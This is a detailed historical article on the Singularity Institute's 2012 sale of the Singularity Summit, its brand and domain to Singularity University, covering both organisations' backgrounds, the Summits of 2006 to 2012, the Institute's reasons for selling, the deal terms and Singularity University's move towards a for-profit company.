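# The 2012 sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University

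## The conference and the two organisations before the sale, 2000 to 2011

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University (SU). The Institute was a small Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of self-improving artificial intelligence, while SU teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. The sale included the Institute's name and web domain, and the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month. SU announced the purchase on 6 December, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

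### One word, two ideas

Both organisations took their names from the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes the world in ways that cannot be predicted. The word comes from astrophysics, where it means a place, such as the inside of a black hole, where the ordinary rules of physics fail. Writers on technology have used the word for several ideas, and the Institute and SU leaned towards different ones.

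The Institute was concerned with the intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965 (Time, 2011). Suppose someone builds a machine better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge called this scenario the "singularity" in the 1980s. If the argument holds, a great deal depends on the goals of the first such machine, because its makers might not be able to correct them later.

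Accelerating change, the idea closest to SU's teaching, starts from the falling price of computing. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote the 2005 best-seller *The Singularity Is Near*, plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy and found that the amount had doubled every couple of years. The curve held when he extended it back to 1900, through vacuum tubes and relays. He found similar curves for the price of computer memory, the cost of sequencing DNA and the number of internet hosts. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty, so Kurzweil thinks people underestimate future change because they tend to project in straight lines. He extended his curves to predict human-level machine intelligence by the end of the 2020s and a singularity in 2045.

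The two ideas are compatible. Kurzweil also expected machines to overtake people, and he admitted to Time that nobody could remove the risk entirely. But in the first idea one invention is decisive and potentially fatal, while the second describes a broad trend that people can study, join and profit from. The Next Web (2011) divided believers in the singularity into optimists such as Kurzweil and pessimists such as Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president. In *Machine Intelligence*, written for Forbes, Myers (2009) reported Vassar's forecast that people after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today.

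### The Institute and Singularity University

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines, citing the Institute's tax returns, gives its first stated purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. "Friendly" was the Institute's term for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In 2007 the Institute widened its purpose to include building a community of researchers on safe AI, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

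The Institute's public writing was slower to change. In April 2006 a reader of the longevity blog Fight Aging! quoted passages from its website about hastening the singularity's arrival, and asked how they fitted with its members' professed fear of disaster. Someone answering for the Institute conceded that parts of the site were four or five years out of date, and said the Institute was not confident an intelligence explosion would turn out well. The Institute planned to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if so, to build it.

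Kurzweil later founded SU with Peter Diamandis, who also ran the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats. In February 2009, the Financial Times reported that Google and NASA were backing a school to prepare scientists for an era of machines cleverer than people (Gelles, 2009). SU described its mission in milder terms, without mentioning superhuman machines. It would educate leaders to "facilitate the development of exponentially advancing technologies" and so address humanity's "grand challenges". SU was not an accredited university. It offered courses to graduate students and executives from its base at NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley.

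JoshuaFox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that SU's work had little to do with the singularity, even as Kurzweil defined it. Kurzweil wrote of a transformation of human life around the 2040s, but according to the post, SU taught next-generation technology and spent little time on that transformation. The post also reports that Yudkowsky called SU's activity "technoyay".

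Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, replied under the post that SU would surely contest this, arguing that in Kurzweil's sense the singularity is acceleration carried to the point where it transforms the world, and that SU was helping people to contribute to that acceleration or at least to ride it. JoshuaFox answered that Kurzweil focuses on a future stage of extremely fast change and SU on the present, slower one, but he allowed that "singularity" could now cover both. Both men sympathised with the Institute, so the exchange presents SU's case only at second hand.

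### The Summits of 2006 to 2011

The first Summit was a free, one-day event held on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the organisers' press release to a futurist mailing list, along with the question each speaker would address. Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, would ask whether the singularity would arrive gradually or suddenly, and how people would stay in control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would consider whether superintelligence could reduce other risks to human survival, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won a $2 million race for driverless cars, would compare AI with human skill. Yudkowsky would discuss how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

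The organisers did not present the singularity as settled fact. Todd Davies of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on people and computers, said in the release that some people worked to hasten it while others thought it unlikely or dangerous. *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an event listing on Upcoming, added another definition to Good's and Kurzweil's, calling the singularity an "event horizon" past which existing models of technological development are no longer reliable.

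Accounts of who founded the Summit differ. The 2006 press release listed the Symbolic Systems Program as the host and the Institute as one of six co-sponsors. When Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the Institute the principal driving force, Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate: "this isn't an SIAI event -- it's a Stanford event". Sixteen months later, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) explained why expert discussion of AI had to expand, "which is why I have created the summit".

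Later accounts credit more founders. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute's own page on the conference, names three: the Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. Time called Kurzweil a co-founder, and JoshuaFox wrote that the Institute launched the Summit with Kurzweil, without mentioning Thiel.

These versions are fairly easy to reconcile. Stanford was the formal host in 2006, but the Institute was the sole named organiser by 2007. The three founders on MIRI's list had all supported the first event. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and his website, KurzweilAI.net, co-sponsored the event. Thiel moderated with Emerson, and Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was another co-sponsor. Thiel had already matched $100,000 of donations to the Institute that winter and joined its board of advisers in February. Emerson attributed Thiel's interest partly to Yudkowsky's work.

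The Summit's format became more regular from 2007. MIRI describes two days of talks by about 25 speakers, held in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternating between there and New York. This description doesn't fit every Summit, since the first lasted one day and Timelines gives only one date for the third. The dates below follow Timelines, and the speakers come from MIRI's list of talks.

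| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Kurzweil; Bostrom; the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | The roboticist Rodney Brooks; Peter Norvig of Google |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Vinge; Diamandis; Justin Rattner of Intel |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | The philosopher David Chalmers; the software designer Stephen Wolfram |
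| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | The physicist Max Tegmark; David Ferrucci, who worked on IBM's Watson |

The Summit's subject matter broadened over these years. The theme in 2007 was AI and the future of humanity, and most talks kept to it, including computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's on the nature of self-improving AI. Time reported that life extension was the most discussed topic after AI at the 2010 event, where the speakers included an expert on the minds of grey parrots and the magician James Randi. MIRI lists 24 talks and discussions for 2011, on topics including regenerative medicine, swarms of robots and economic stagnation. Only Yudkowsky's, on open problems in friendly AI, has the Institute's main concern in its title. Titles are a rough guide to what speakers said,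 but JoshuaFox, a follower of the Institute, came to the same view, that the Summit had always been off-topic for it and was "more SU-like than SI-like".

There is little evidence on attendance. Myers reported more than 800 people at the 2009 Summit, including two hedge-fund managers from London who said the singularity mattered to their long-term investments. MIRI's page describes the event as "regularly" attracting over 800 people but gives no yearly figures.

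The Summit received considerable press coverage for a small nonprofit's conference, and much of it was amused. Scientific American assured readers that Chalmers, one of the 2009 speakers, was not insane, and said that some of the other ideas "careened into what seemed like science fiction". A live blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) found most of the first day's talks dry and too short for their technical detail. Myers sought out a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away, and who said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, on the 2010 event, called the Summit the world's leading forum of its kind and asked whether futurists were leading everyone towards a "nerdocalypse".

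The most prominent piece was Time's. MIRI's page dates it to 2010, but it appeared in February 2011. According to Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology*, it was the cover story of the 21 February issue. The article described the 2010 Summit as a blend of Davos and a UFO convention. It was mainly about Kurzweil and gave the Institute only a few sentences, one of them about its aim of making AI friendly.

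### Kurzweil's place in both organisations

Kurzweil was the public face of both the Summit and SU. He appeared at every Summit from 2006 to 2011. The New Atlantis reported that when he came on stage in 2009, the master of ceremonies introduced him as the reason everyone was there. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported the Summit's move to New York that year. The Singularity Institute (2009) announced the move a day later, billing him as a co-founder of SU and quoting his praise for the Summit as "the premier conference on the Singularity". Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil*, a profile on its website, lists him as co-founder, chancellor and board member.

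Kurzweil's position at the Institute is harder to establish. JoshuaFox first wrote that Kurzweil had sat on its board from 2007 to 2010, relying on Wikipedia and a vague memory of seeing his name in a list of directors. Muehlhauser doubted this and thought Kurzweil had attended one board meeting at most. He added that, as far as he could tell from the minutes, a miscommunication with Emerson had left Kurzweil unaware that he was on the board for most of his supposed term. JoshuaFox then changed the post to say that Kurzweil had served "in varying capacities" up to 2010.

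Muehlhauser's version is the better supported of the two because he had access to the minutes. But he joined the Institute only in 2011, said he had no first-hand knowledge, and cited neither Kurzweil nor Emerson. If he was right, Kurzweil had little role in governing the Institute and was connected to it mainly through the Summit.

### What the Summit brought in

The Institute at first treated the Summit as outreach and was willing to keep tickets cheap. Emerson set the 2007 price at $50, including lunches and a reception, and said such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498. By 2010 the Institute was telling readers, in an invitation that the Lifeboat Foundation carried on its blog, that the ticket price was a tax-deductible donation, "almost all" of which would support its research and academic work.

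The Institute gave a more modest account in private. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff about the Institute's work and finances. In the notes Karnofsky later published, they describe the Summit as "(slightly) revenue-positive". The claim about ticket money looks generous in comparison. It could be literally true if sponsors covered most of the costs, but a conference that barely pays for itself leaves little for research.

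It is also unclear how staff calculated the surplus. Eight hundred tickets at the 2009 price would have brought in just under $400,000 before discounts, so a slight surplus would imply costs of a similar size. Costs that high are hard to reconcile with the total expenses of around $500,000 a year that staff gave in the same conversation, unless that total excluded the conference. Staff may or may not have counted their own time as a cost. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had a salary of about $50,000 and was also executive producer of the Summits from 2010. Karnofsky and the staff agreed that the financial figures were rough estimates.

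The Summit could still have been worth running for the standing it gave the Institute. JoshuaFox called it the Institute's main means of publicity, a way to get admired scientists and entrepreneurs to give "tacit endorsement" to its seriousness, if not its views, by appearing on stage. Karnofsky was not persuaded by that kind of endorsement. He told the staff that many impressive people had loose connections with the Institute, such as having spoken at the Summit, but that few explicitly backed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied by naming two who did, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both were donors, and Tallinn had become one after spending several days going round the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas.

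## Why the Institute gave up its conference, late 2011 to autumn 2012

According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), SU approached the Institute in late 2011 about acquiring the Summit, and the deal closed a year later. This account appears in a tribute to Michael Vassar, who had built up the conference as president. The Institute called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". In the start-up world, an exit is a founder's profitable sale of a company.

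The approach roughly coincided with a change of leadership. By January 2013, Muehlhauser had led the Institute for just over a year. Vassar had left the top job more than a year earlier but stayed on the board. SU's interest explains how a sale came up, but not why the Institute agreed to it. The Institute and its followers have given several reasons for that decision, some of them only after the sale.

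### The Summit's place in the 2011 plan

A few months before the approach, the Institute planned to keep and enlarge the Summit. Its *Strategic Plan*, dated August 2011, lists the Summit last of four near-term priorities, after research, outreach and fundraising, and a better-run organisation. The list is unnumbered, but Muehlhauser treated it as a ranking in January 2013, when he called the Summit the fourth priority.

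Although the Summit came last, the Institute wanted to continue it because it was "beginning to yield a profit" while reaching more people. The Institute planned to look for corporate sponsors and, if finances allowed, to hold Summits abroad, perhaps in Australia. It expected the conference to keep growing even if donations stayed flat. Staff had been less hopeful in February, when they told Karnofsky (2011) that the Summit was only slightly revenue-positive.

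The Institute did want to hand over its rationality training, meaning courses in clearer reasoning, to a new organization. *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, an appeal to LessWrong readers to name the organization, describes plans for it to run seminars and an annual conference of its own. The new body became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. So the Institute was already separating its core work from the rest in 2011, and it put the Summit among the things to keep. The plan contains one hint that events were a strain. The Institute wanted lines of credit to smooth out the "cash-flow pinches" that came from paying staff and renting event spaces.

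### From building a movement to doing research

The Institute put a change of purpose first among its reasons. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that the sale was part of the biggest shift in the Institute's operations since the Summit began, which he summed up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He wrote that for twelve years the Institute had mostly worked on "movement-building", using the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes to gather supporters and find people who might do its unusual kind of research. He said this community was now large enough for the Institute to hire qualified researchers, if it could afford them.

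A conference that attracts talent is most valuable to an organisation that lacks talent. If the Institute was now short of money for salaries instead, it made sense to sell the conference. It intended to set aside most of the money for Friendly AI researchers.

There is also evidence that the shift was real. Muehlhauser reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, although his count included some that journals had delayed until 2013. In November 2012, Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues spent a week in Berkeley on a single problem in Friendly AI, mainly to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They thought the results were enough for one to three papers. In January, MIRI (2013) described itself as having "a singular focus on research" now that CFAR had the rationality work and SU had the Summit.

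Still, Muehlhauser was writing after the deal, in a letter that also asked for donations, where a change of purpose sounds better than a need for cash. A change of purpose also doesn't explain why the Institute could not both run the Summit and do research. If the Summit covered its costs, as the 2011 plan implied, it would have taken little from the researchers except attention.

Staffing may have been part of the reason. MIRI mainly credits Vassar and Amy Willey with the Summit's success. Vassar had left his post before the sale, and Willey moved to Michigan towards the end of 2012, so keeping the conference would have meant finding someone else to run it. But the Institute did not give this as a reason, and it named the sale as one cause of Willey's departure, so the decision to sell may have come before her decision to leave.

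### The trouble with the name

By mid-2012 some people at the Institute had come to see the word "singularity" as a liability. On 19 June one of them asked LessWrong readers for alternatives in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012). The post opens with a potential supporter who sent an AI researcher the Institute's summary of its case and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary never mentions. The author blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, after which most people took the singularity to mean accelerating change. A British friend had stopped using the word when discussing AI risk because acquaintances thought that kind of singularity "a bit mental".

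Readers disagreed. One knew of a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name alone. Another asked whether anyone had more than anecdotes to justify such an expensive step. A third thought the name was useful because it attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas about the future.

The author wrote that the Institute "almost certainly won't change our name within the next year", but it changed its name seven months later. SU had approached the Institute at least half a year before the post, so either the author did not know how the talks stood or the talks did not yet cover the name. Either way, the Institute was uneasy about the word "Singularity" before it agreed to give it up, but the agreement seems to have determined when the name changed.

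The Institute said it made that agreement because people confused it with SU. One person at the Institute told a contact that SU had acquired the Summit, and the contact replied with a sales pitch addressed to the Summit's new owner. A supporter had a friend in the Bay Area who claimed to know lots of people at the Institute but named only people the supporter didn't know, because the friend meant SU. Another supporter said that almost every journalist mixed the two up, while a third could recall seeing it happen online only once, in a British newspaper. JoshuaFox had heard SU graduates shorten the university's name to "Singularity", as in "I was at Singularity last week".

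The press sometimes added to the confusion. Scientific American (2010) said that Kurzweil had launched SU and was also director of the Institute. He may have been on the Institute's board at the time, at least on paper, but a reader would reasonably have concluded that he ran both organizations.

These are anecdotes, nearly all from the Institute's side, and they explain the new name better than the sale of the conference, since the Institute could have renamed itself and kept the Summit. One reader of the June post proposed nearly the reverse of what happened, suggesting that a new organisation work on AI risk while the old one sponsored the Summit. But once SU was going to own the Singularity Summit, a separate Singularity Institute would have been even harder to explain.

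### A stage for other people's ideas

Some followers thought the Institute should never have been running such a conference. JoshuaFox made this case in *The Singularity Wars*, two months after the sale. He wrote that speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and that even the Institute's own representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion into rationality and the scientific process. Larks, a commenter and past donor, was "delighted" by the sale. Larks found it bizarre that the Institute had given stage time to people who did not really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that it had stopped.

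Both compared the sale to the Coase theorem in economics, which holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining is easy, an asset will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it first. On this view, SU could make better use of a broad technology conference and of the word "singularity", so both sides gained from a trade. This reading is plausible, but Muehlhauser did not describe the Summit as off-topic in his letters to supporters. JoshuaFox was also not a detached observer, since MIRI's January newsletter lists Joshua Fox as a research associate.

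The Institute had often argued the opposite. In its 2011 plan, it counted the Summit's well-known past speakers as an asset because they made it easier to recruit others, and it named three who had gone on to do work relevant to its mission: David Chalmers, Stephen Omohundro and James Miller. Chalmers was already interested in the subject, having first come across the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, but he developed his ideas about it in a talk at the 2009 Summit and then in a paper.

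Jaan Tallinn, a donor, also called the Summit valuable as a place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas in a 2011 conversation (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Muehlhauser was still arguing for its value in 2012, months after SU's approach, when he credited it with bringing in Tomer Kagan, a donor who joined the board.

The Summit's breadth also brought in sceptics and reporters. Carl Zimmer, a science journalist, attended the 2009 event for an article. *Can You Live Forever?* weighed the speakers' predictions against the views of more doubtful scientists. Three years later Zimmer was on the Summit's programme with a talk on viruses. Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell (2010) that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but that he would attend that year's Summit, and he encouraged others interested in the subject to do the same.

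However, publicity for the Summit did not always promote the Institute. One reader of the June 2012 post knew someone who had assumed that the Summit was all the Institute did. Another thought a separation would be difficult because the conference provided "a lot of their revenue", which could be true of gross income even if the surplus was small. By giving up the conference, the Institute was losing a source of useful contacts, but the conference mostly promoted other people's work.

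### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

Halfway between SU's approach and the sale, the Institute received its most thorough public criticism. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, posted the essay on LessWrong on 11 May, after Muehlhauser had read a draft.

Three of the objections concerned the Institute's ideas. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute built a supposedly Friendly AI and switched it on, the chance of disaster would be above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible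 routes and displays the best one for the user to consider, while an agent would choose a route and act on it. Karnofsky thought an advanced AI could work as a tool and would be much safer that way. Finally, he thought the Institute's picture of the future was so specific that its work on Friendliness would probably be irrelevant.

The rest of the essay was about the organisation. Karnofsky still saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and was troubled by the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the annual budget was $541,080. He also complained that the Institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. On balance, he thought withholding money from the Institute would probably serve its mission better than donating.

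Seven months after Karnofsky accused it of neglecting research, the Institute sold its conference and announced a pivot to research. His complaint about time is the part of the critique most relevant to the sale, but his examples of distraction were LessWrong posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. He mentioned the Summit only when discussing endorsements, and he did not suggest selling it. Having watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak there, he suspected that both disagreed with the Institute's particular views and might support it because of the Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology.

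The order of events also counts against the critique as a cause of the sale. SU had already approached the Institute before the essay appeared, and the Institute had planned to spin off its rationality training since August 2011. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute was undergoing "comprehensive changes", and pointed to September 2011, when he and a new development director had joined. He accepted much of the criticism of its past management, so the essay may have strengthened the case for a narrower organisation. But only the timing links the essay to the sale. Muehlhauser's letters to supporters about the sale do not mention the essay, and his reply to Karnofsky cited the Summit as a point in the Institute's favour.

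### The last original Summit, October 2012

The seventh and last of the original Summits took place on 13 and 14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Center in San Francisco. Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012), a reader's notice, listed its themes as "Minds and Machines" and "Emerging Technologies and Science". The organisers expected more than 800 people, according to the press release in RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012). In Mic's *Human Immortality* (2012), a first-hand report, the data scientist Hamdan Azhar wrote that several hundred people attended, most commonly white men aged 20 to 40 with some technical background.

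The Summit's programme covered much more than the technological singularity, although Gizmodo (2012) called it one of the leading academic forums on that subject. MIRI lists sixteen sessions after the opening remarks, and only three have AI or the singularity in their titles. Temple Grandin, a professor of animal science, spoke about different ways of thinking, and the Nobel Prize-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman took questions. Other sessions covered personal genomics and health data.

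Some talks did address the Institute's concerns. Muehlhauser told the audience that an advanced AI was unlikely to suit humanity's goals by default, and that the key to saving the world was new mathematics for making AI friendly. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, presented a study of 257 predictions about AI, written with the Institute's Kaj Sotala. They reported that many forecasters, whether writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, had predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and that experts did no better than anyone else. The Institute has since added a warning to its summary that an error in the dataset affected the findings.

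Steven Pinker's talk is a good example of what Larks objected to. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, presented evidence that violence has declined over history and, as Azhar noticed, never mentioned the singularity. In 2008 he had said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Kurzweil spoke next and used Pinker's findings as further support for his argument that life improves exponentially and will continue to do so.

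Azhar found this the weakest part of Kurzweil's case. If the singularity is a break that nobody can see past, we can't use earlier trends to predict what comes after it. When Azhar asked him about this at the party that evening, Kurzweil predicted that the improvements would continue.

Another exchange drew criticism from people who shared Kurzweil's hopes. A man in his sixties asked whether the two of them would live long enough to benefit, and Kurzweil replied that in 25 years medicine would be adding a year of life for every year that passed. *Reporting on the 2012 Singularity Summit* (2012), on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, called this possible only if at least $300 million for research arrived the next day.

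Muehlhauser later called the event the Institute's most professional Summit yet. There is no sign that the audience knew it would be the last one the Institute would own. Neither Azhar's report nor Fight Aging!'s post mentions a sale, although SU had approached the Institute about a year earlier.

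## The agreement announced on 6 December 2012

SU bought the Singularity Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web domain singularity.org from the Institute. Singularity University (2012) set out the terms in a press release that is still the most detailed public account. The Institute would continue its work under a new name it had yet to choose, and would "remain as co-producers of the Singularity Summit in some succeeding years". SU would pay the Institute, but the release gave no figure.

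SU acquired the conference first, writing that it "has acquired" the Summit and "will also acquire" the brand and the domain. The delay was presumably because the Institute needed time to pick a name and move its website. On 30 January 2013 MIRI was still using singularity.org and expected to launch a new site at intelligence.org before 5 March.

SU's company also came to hold the "Singularity Summit" trademark, which appears in Gleanmark's list of the company's marks, *Singularity Education Group*. The application was filed on 30 September 2009, three days before that year's Summit opened, and the mark was registered in June 2010. The Institute presumably applied for it, since it was running the conference at the time, but the list gives neither the original applicant nor the date of any transfer.

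SU was buying assets from the Institute, which remained a separate organisation with its own staff and research. MIRI told supporters in January that its mission was unchanged. It could also still use its recordings of past Summits, regardless of who now owned them. In December a volunteer was transcribing videos of that October's talks for the Institute, and MIRI has kept an archive of Summit talks on its website.

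### How the Institute described the sale

The Institute told its supporters about the sale in its December newsletter, which one reader forwarded to three online discussion groups on 18 December. The newsletter leaves out some details that SU's description includes.

| Part of the agreement | Singularity University, press release | Singularity Institute, newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| The Summit | SU has acquired it | SU has acquired it |
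| The "Singularity Institute" brand | SU will acquire it | No mention |
| The domain singularity.org | SU will acquire it | No mention |
| The Institute's change of name | To prevent future confusion | To reduce brand confusion |
| Co-production of the Summit | "In some succeeding years" | The same words |
| Use of the money | To expand technical research | Mostly for a separate "Friendly AI team" fund |

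The two accounts are compatible. Once the Institute had agreed to sell its name, it needed another, and the confusion between the two organisations gave both a reason to include the name in the deal. Muehlhauser gave the same reason in SU's release. But a supporter who read only the newsletter would have thought the Institute was changing its name to be clear or polite, not learned that SU was buying the old one. Similarly, MIRI's January announcement said that the Institute had "also agreed" to change its name and would soon leave singularity.org, but didn't explain that the domain was part of the sale.

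The omission may be innocent, since the newsletter item was short and SU had already published the terms, but it affects how to read any figure for the price. The Institute called the money "funds from the Summit acquisition", whereas SU's release implies that the agreement covered a conference, a name and a web address together. Neither side said how much each part was worth.

The newsletter also announced that several supporters would match donations up to a total of $115,000 until 5 January. Donors might reasonably have wondered whether the Institute still needed money after the sale. The Institute explained that the money set aside for the Friendly AI team would not pay for its daily operations or other programmes.

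In SU's release, Muehlhauser said the meaning of "singularity", a word in both organisations' names, had "broadened" since 2000, when the Institute began investigating "the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". Six months earlier, someone at the Institute had complained on LessWrong that Kurzweil's meaning had crowded out the Institute's own. Muehlhauser was pleased that the Summit was going to an organisation committed to maintaining its quality as it grew. He also mentioned that the Institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

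Rob Nail, SU's chief executive, said SU was "proud to support" serious research on the implications of AI and called the Institute well respected in that field. Muehlhauser called the payment "funding". These statements make the sale sound partly like a donation, but the release mentions no grant apart from the purchase and no role for SU in the research.

### SU's plans for the Summit

SU planned an "expanded Summit" based on the eight tracks of study it then offered: AI and robotics, energy and environmental systems, biotechnology and bioinformatics, medicine and neuroscience, networks and computing, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, and design.

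SU described the Summit as one of the premier annual conferences on AI, but under this plan AI and robotics would share one of eight tracks. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the original Summit already covered much more than AI. But the Institute had tolerated this breadth, or used it to attract an audience, while SU intended to organize the conference around it.

Nail described SU's mission as making leaders aware of the "disruptive implications and opportunities" of accelerating technologies and helping them become innovators. He expected the Summit to enrich SU's educational content and "innovation pipeline" and to expand its global network. He didn't explain the pipeline, but SU's summer course suggests what he meant. According to Ronald Bailey's column *College of the future* in the magazine Reason, 80 students from 36 countries took the course in 2012. Each team of students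 had to develop a project using a technology that would affect at least a billion people within ten years. A big public conference could bring SU applicants, speakers and investors.

SU was also better placed than the Institute had been to enlarge the Summit. The Institute had only hoped for corporate sponsors, while SU already had twelve corporate partners, including Google, Cisco, GE and Nokia, and had taught people from more than 70 countries since 2009. The release did not give a date, a place or any speakers for the next Summit.

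The Summit was SU's second purchase in just over three weeks. On 14 November, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought Singularity Hub, a news website covering robots, genetics, longevity and AI, again without giving a price. Nail wanted the site to be SU's "media platform", raising awareness of fast-moving technologies and bringing SU's material to a wider public. Readers would get access to lectures from SU's archive. Keith Kleiner, who founded the site in 2008 and was one of SU's original associate founders, stayed on as executive editor and became SU's vice president of media.

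Peter Diamandis, SU's executive chairman, praised the site as an antidote to negative news and a place to read about breakthroughs that were "creating an age of abundance". In the newsletter announcing the Summit's sale, by contrast, the Institute repeated its view that self-improving AI could threaten the survival of the human species. Kleiner pledged that the site's coverage would remain balanced and critical. A later SU help page, *What is Singularity Hub?*, describes all articles except sponsored ones as independent of SU's views.

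On the day of the Summit announcement, the technology blog 33rd Square published *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), which described the two deals as an effort to merge "the various Singularity brands and activities". SU did not describe them that way, but the interpretation fits what it bought. SU already had its own name and announced no use for the name "Singularity Institute", though owning it would at least stop anyone else from using it in the same field. According to Gleanmark, SU had also applied in June 2012 to register "Singularity Labs" as a trademark, but it later abandoned the application.

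### From nonprofit to company

In 2012, SU was considering changing from a nonprofit to a company. In 2011, it was a charity with 16 employees and an income of about $4.4 million, according to its Form 990 on the website Siviq. Most US tax-exempt organisations file this public return each year.

The return shows that SU was becoming more dependent on fees. Donations fell from $2.1 million in 2010 to $1.5 million in 2011, while income from courses rose from $2.4 million to $2.9 million. Half of the 2011 course income, $1.46 million, came from executive programmes lasting four or seven days, which cost $759,000 to run. The ten-week graduate course lost about $150,000. So teaching executives was already profitable, and a conference could help SU find more of them. But SU had only about $1.4 million in cash and savings at the end of 2011, although it could have raised more before the sale.

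In July 2012 Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, reported that SU might become for-profit by the end of the year. A spokesman said SU had not made a final decision and one option was a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public benefit as well as profit. According to state records, a corporation called Singularity Education Group already existed.

An archived version of Wikipedia's *Singularity University* gives a later date, 2013, for the company's incorporation under that name. But it cites a Higher Ed Dive article of 20 July 2012, which can't be evidence for something that happened the following year. The earlier date is therefore more likely for the company's formation, though SU may not have moved its activities into the company until 2013.

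The date when the change was complete is less clear. *Tech super PAC startups could tap billions*, a May 2014 investigative report by the Center for Public Integrity on political committees set up by an SU employee, said SU had "recently transitioned" to a for-profit corporation. Singularity University now calls itself a for-profit California benefit corporation on its website.

The sale of the Summit therefore came after SU had formed the company but possibly before the company had taken over from the nonprofit. The press release names the buyer only as Singularity University, which could mean either. The company later held the Summit trademark, but the nonprofit could have bought it first and passed it on. Knowing which one was the buyer would be useful because the nonprofit, unlike a private company, would have had to include its spending for the year in a public tax return.

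### Press coverage and missing details

The sale seems to have attracted little independent reporting. 33rd Square reprinted most of SU's release, including both leaders' statements, and thanked the Summit as a source of ideas. It also wished SU and "the new Singularity Institute" continued success, although the institute was giving up that name. SU already owned Singularity Hub, an obvious place for a longer report, so coverage there would not have been independent.

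Later mentions were brief and not always accurate. Bailey wrote in early 2013 that SU had become the conference's "official sponsor" in December, which implied that the Institute still owned it. The Center for Public Integrity reported more accurately in 2014 that SU had acquired the Summit in 2012. It also called Thiel a co-founder of the conference, as SU had.

SU's release credits the Institute with founding the Summit in its first paragraph, but credits only Kurzweil and Thiel in its last. MIRI lists all three as founders, so each version is partly right. The second suited SU because it made the purchase look like the return of the Summit to Kurzweil.

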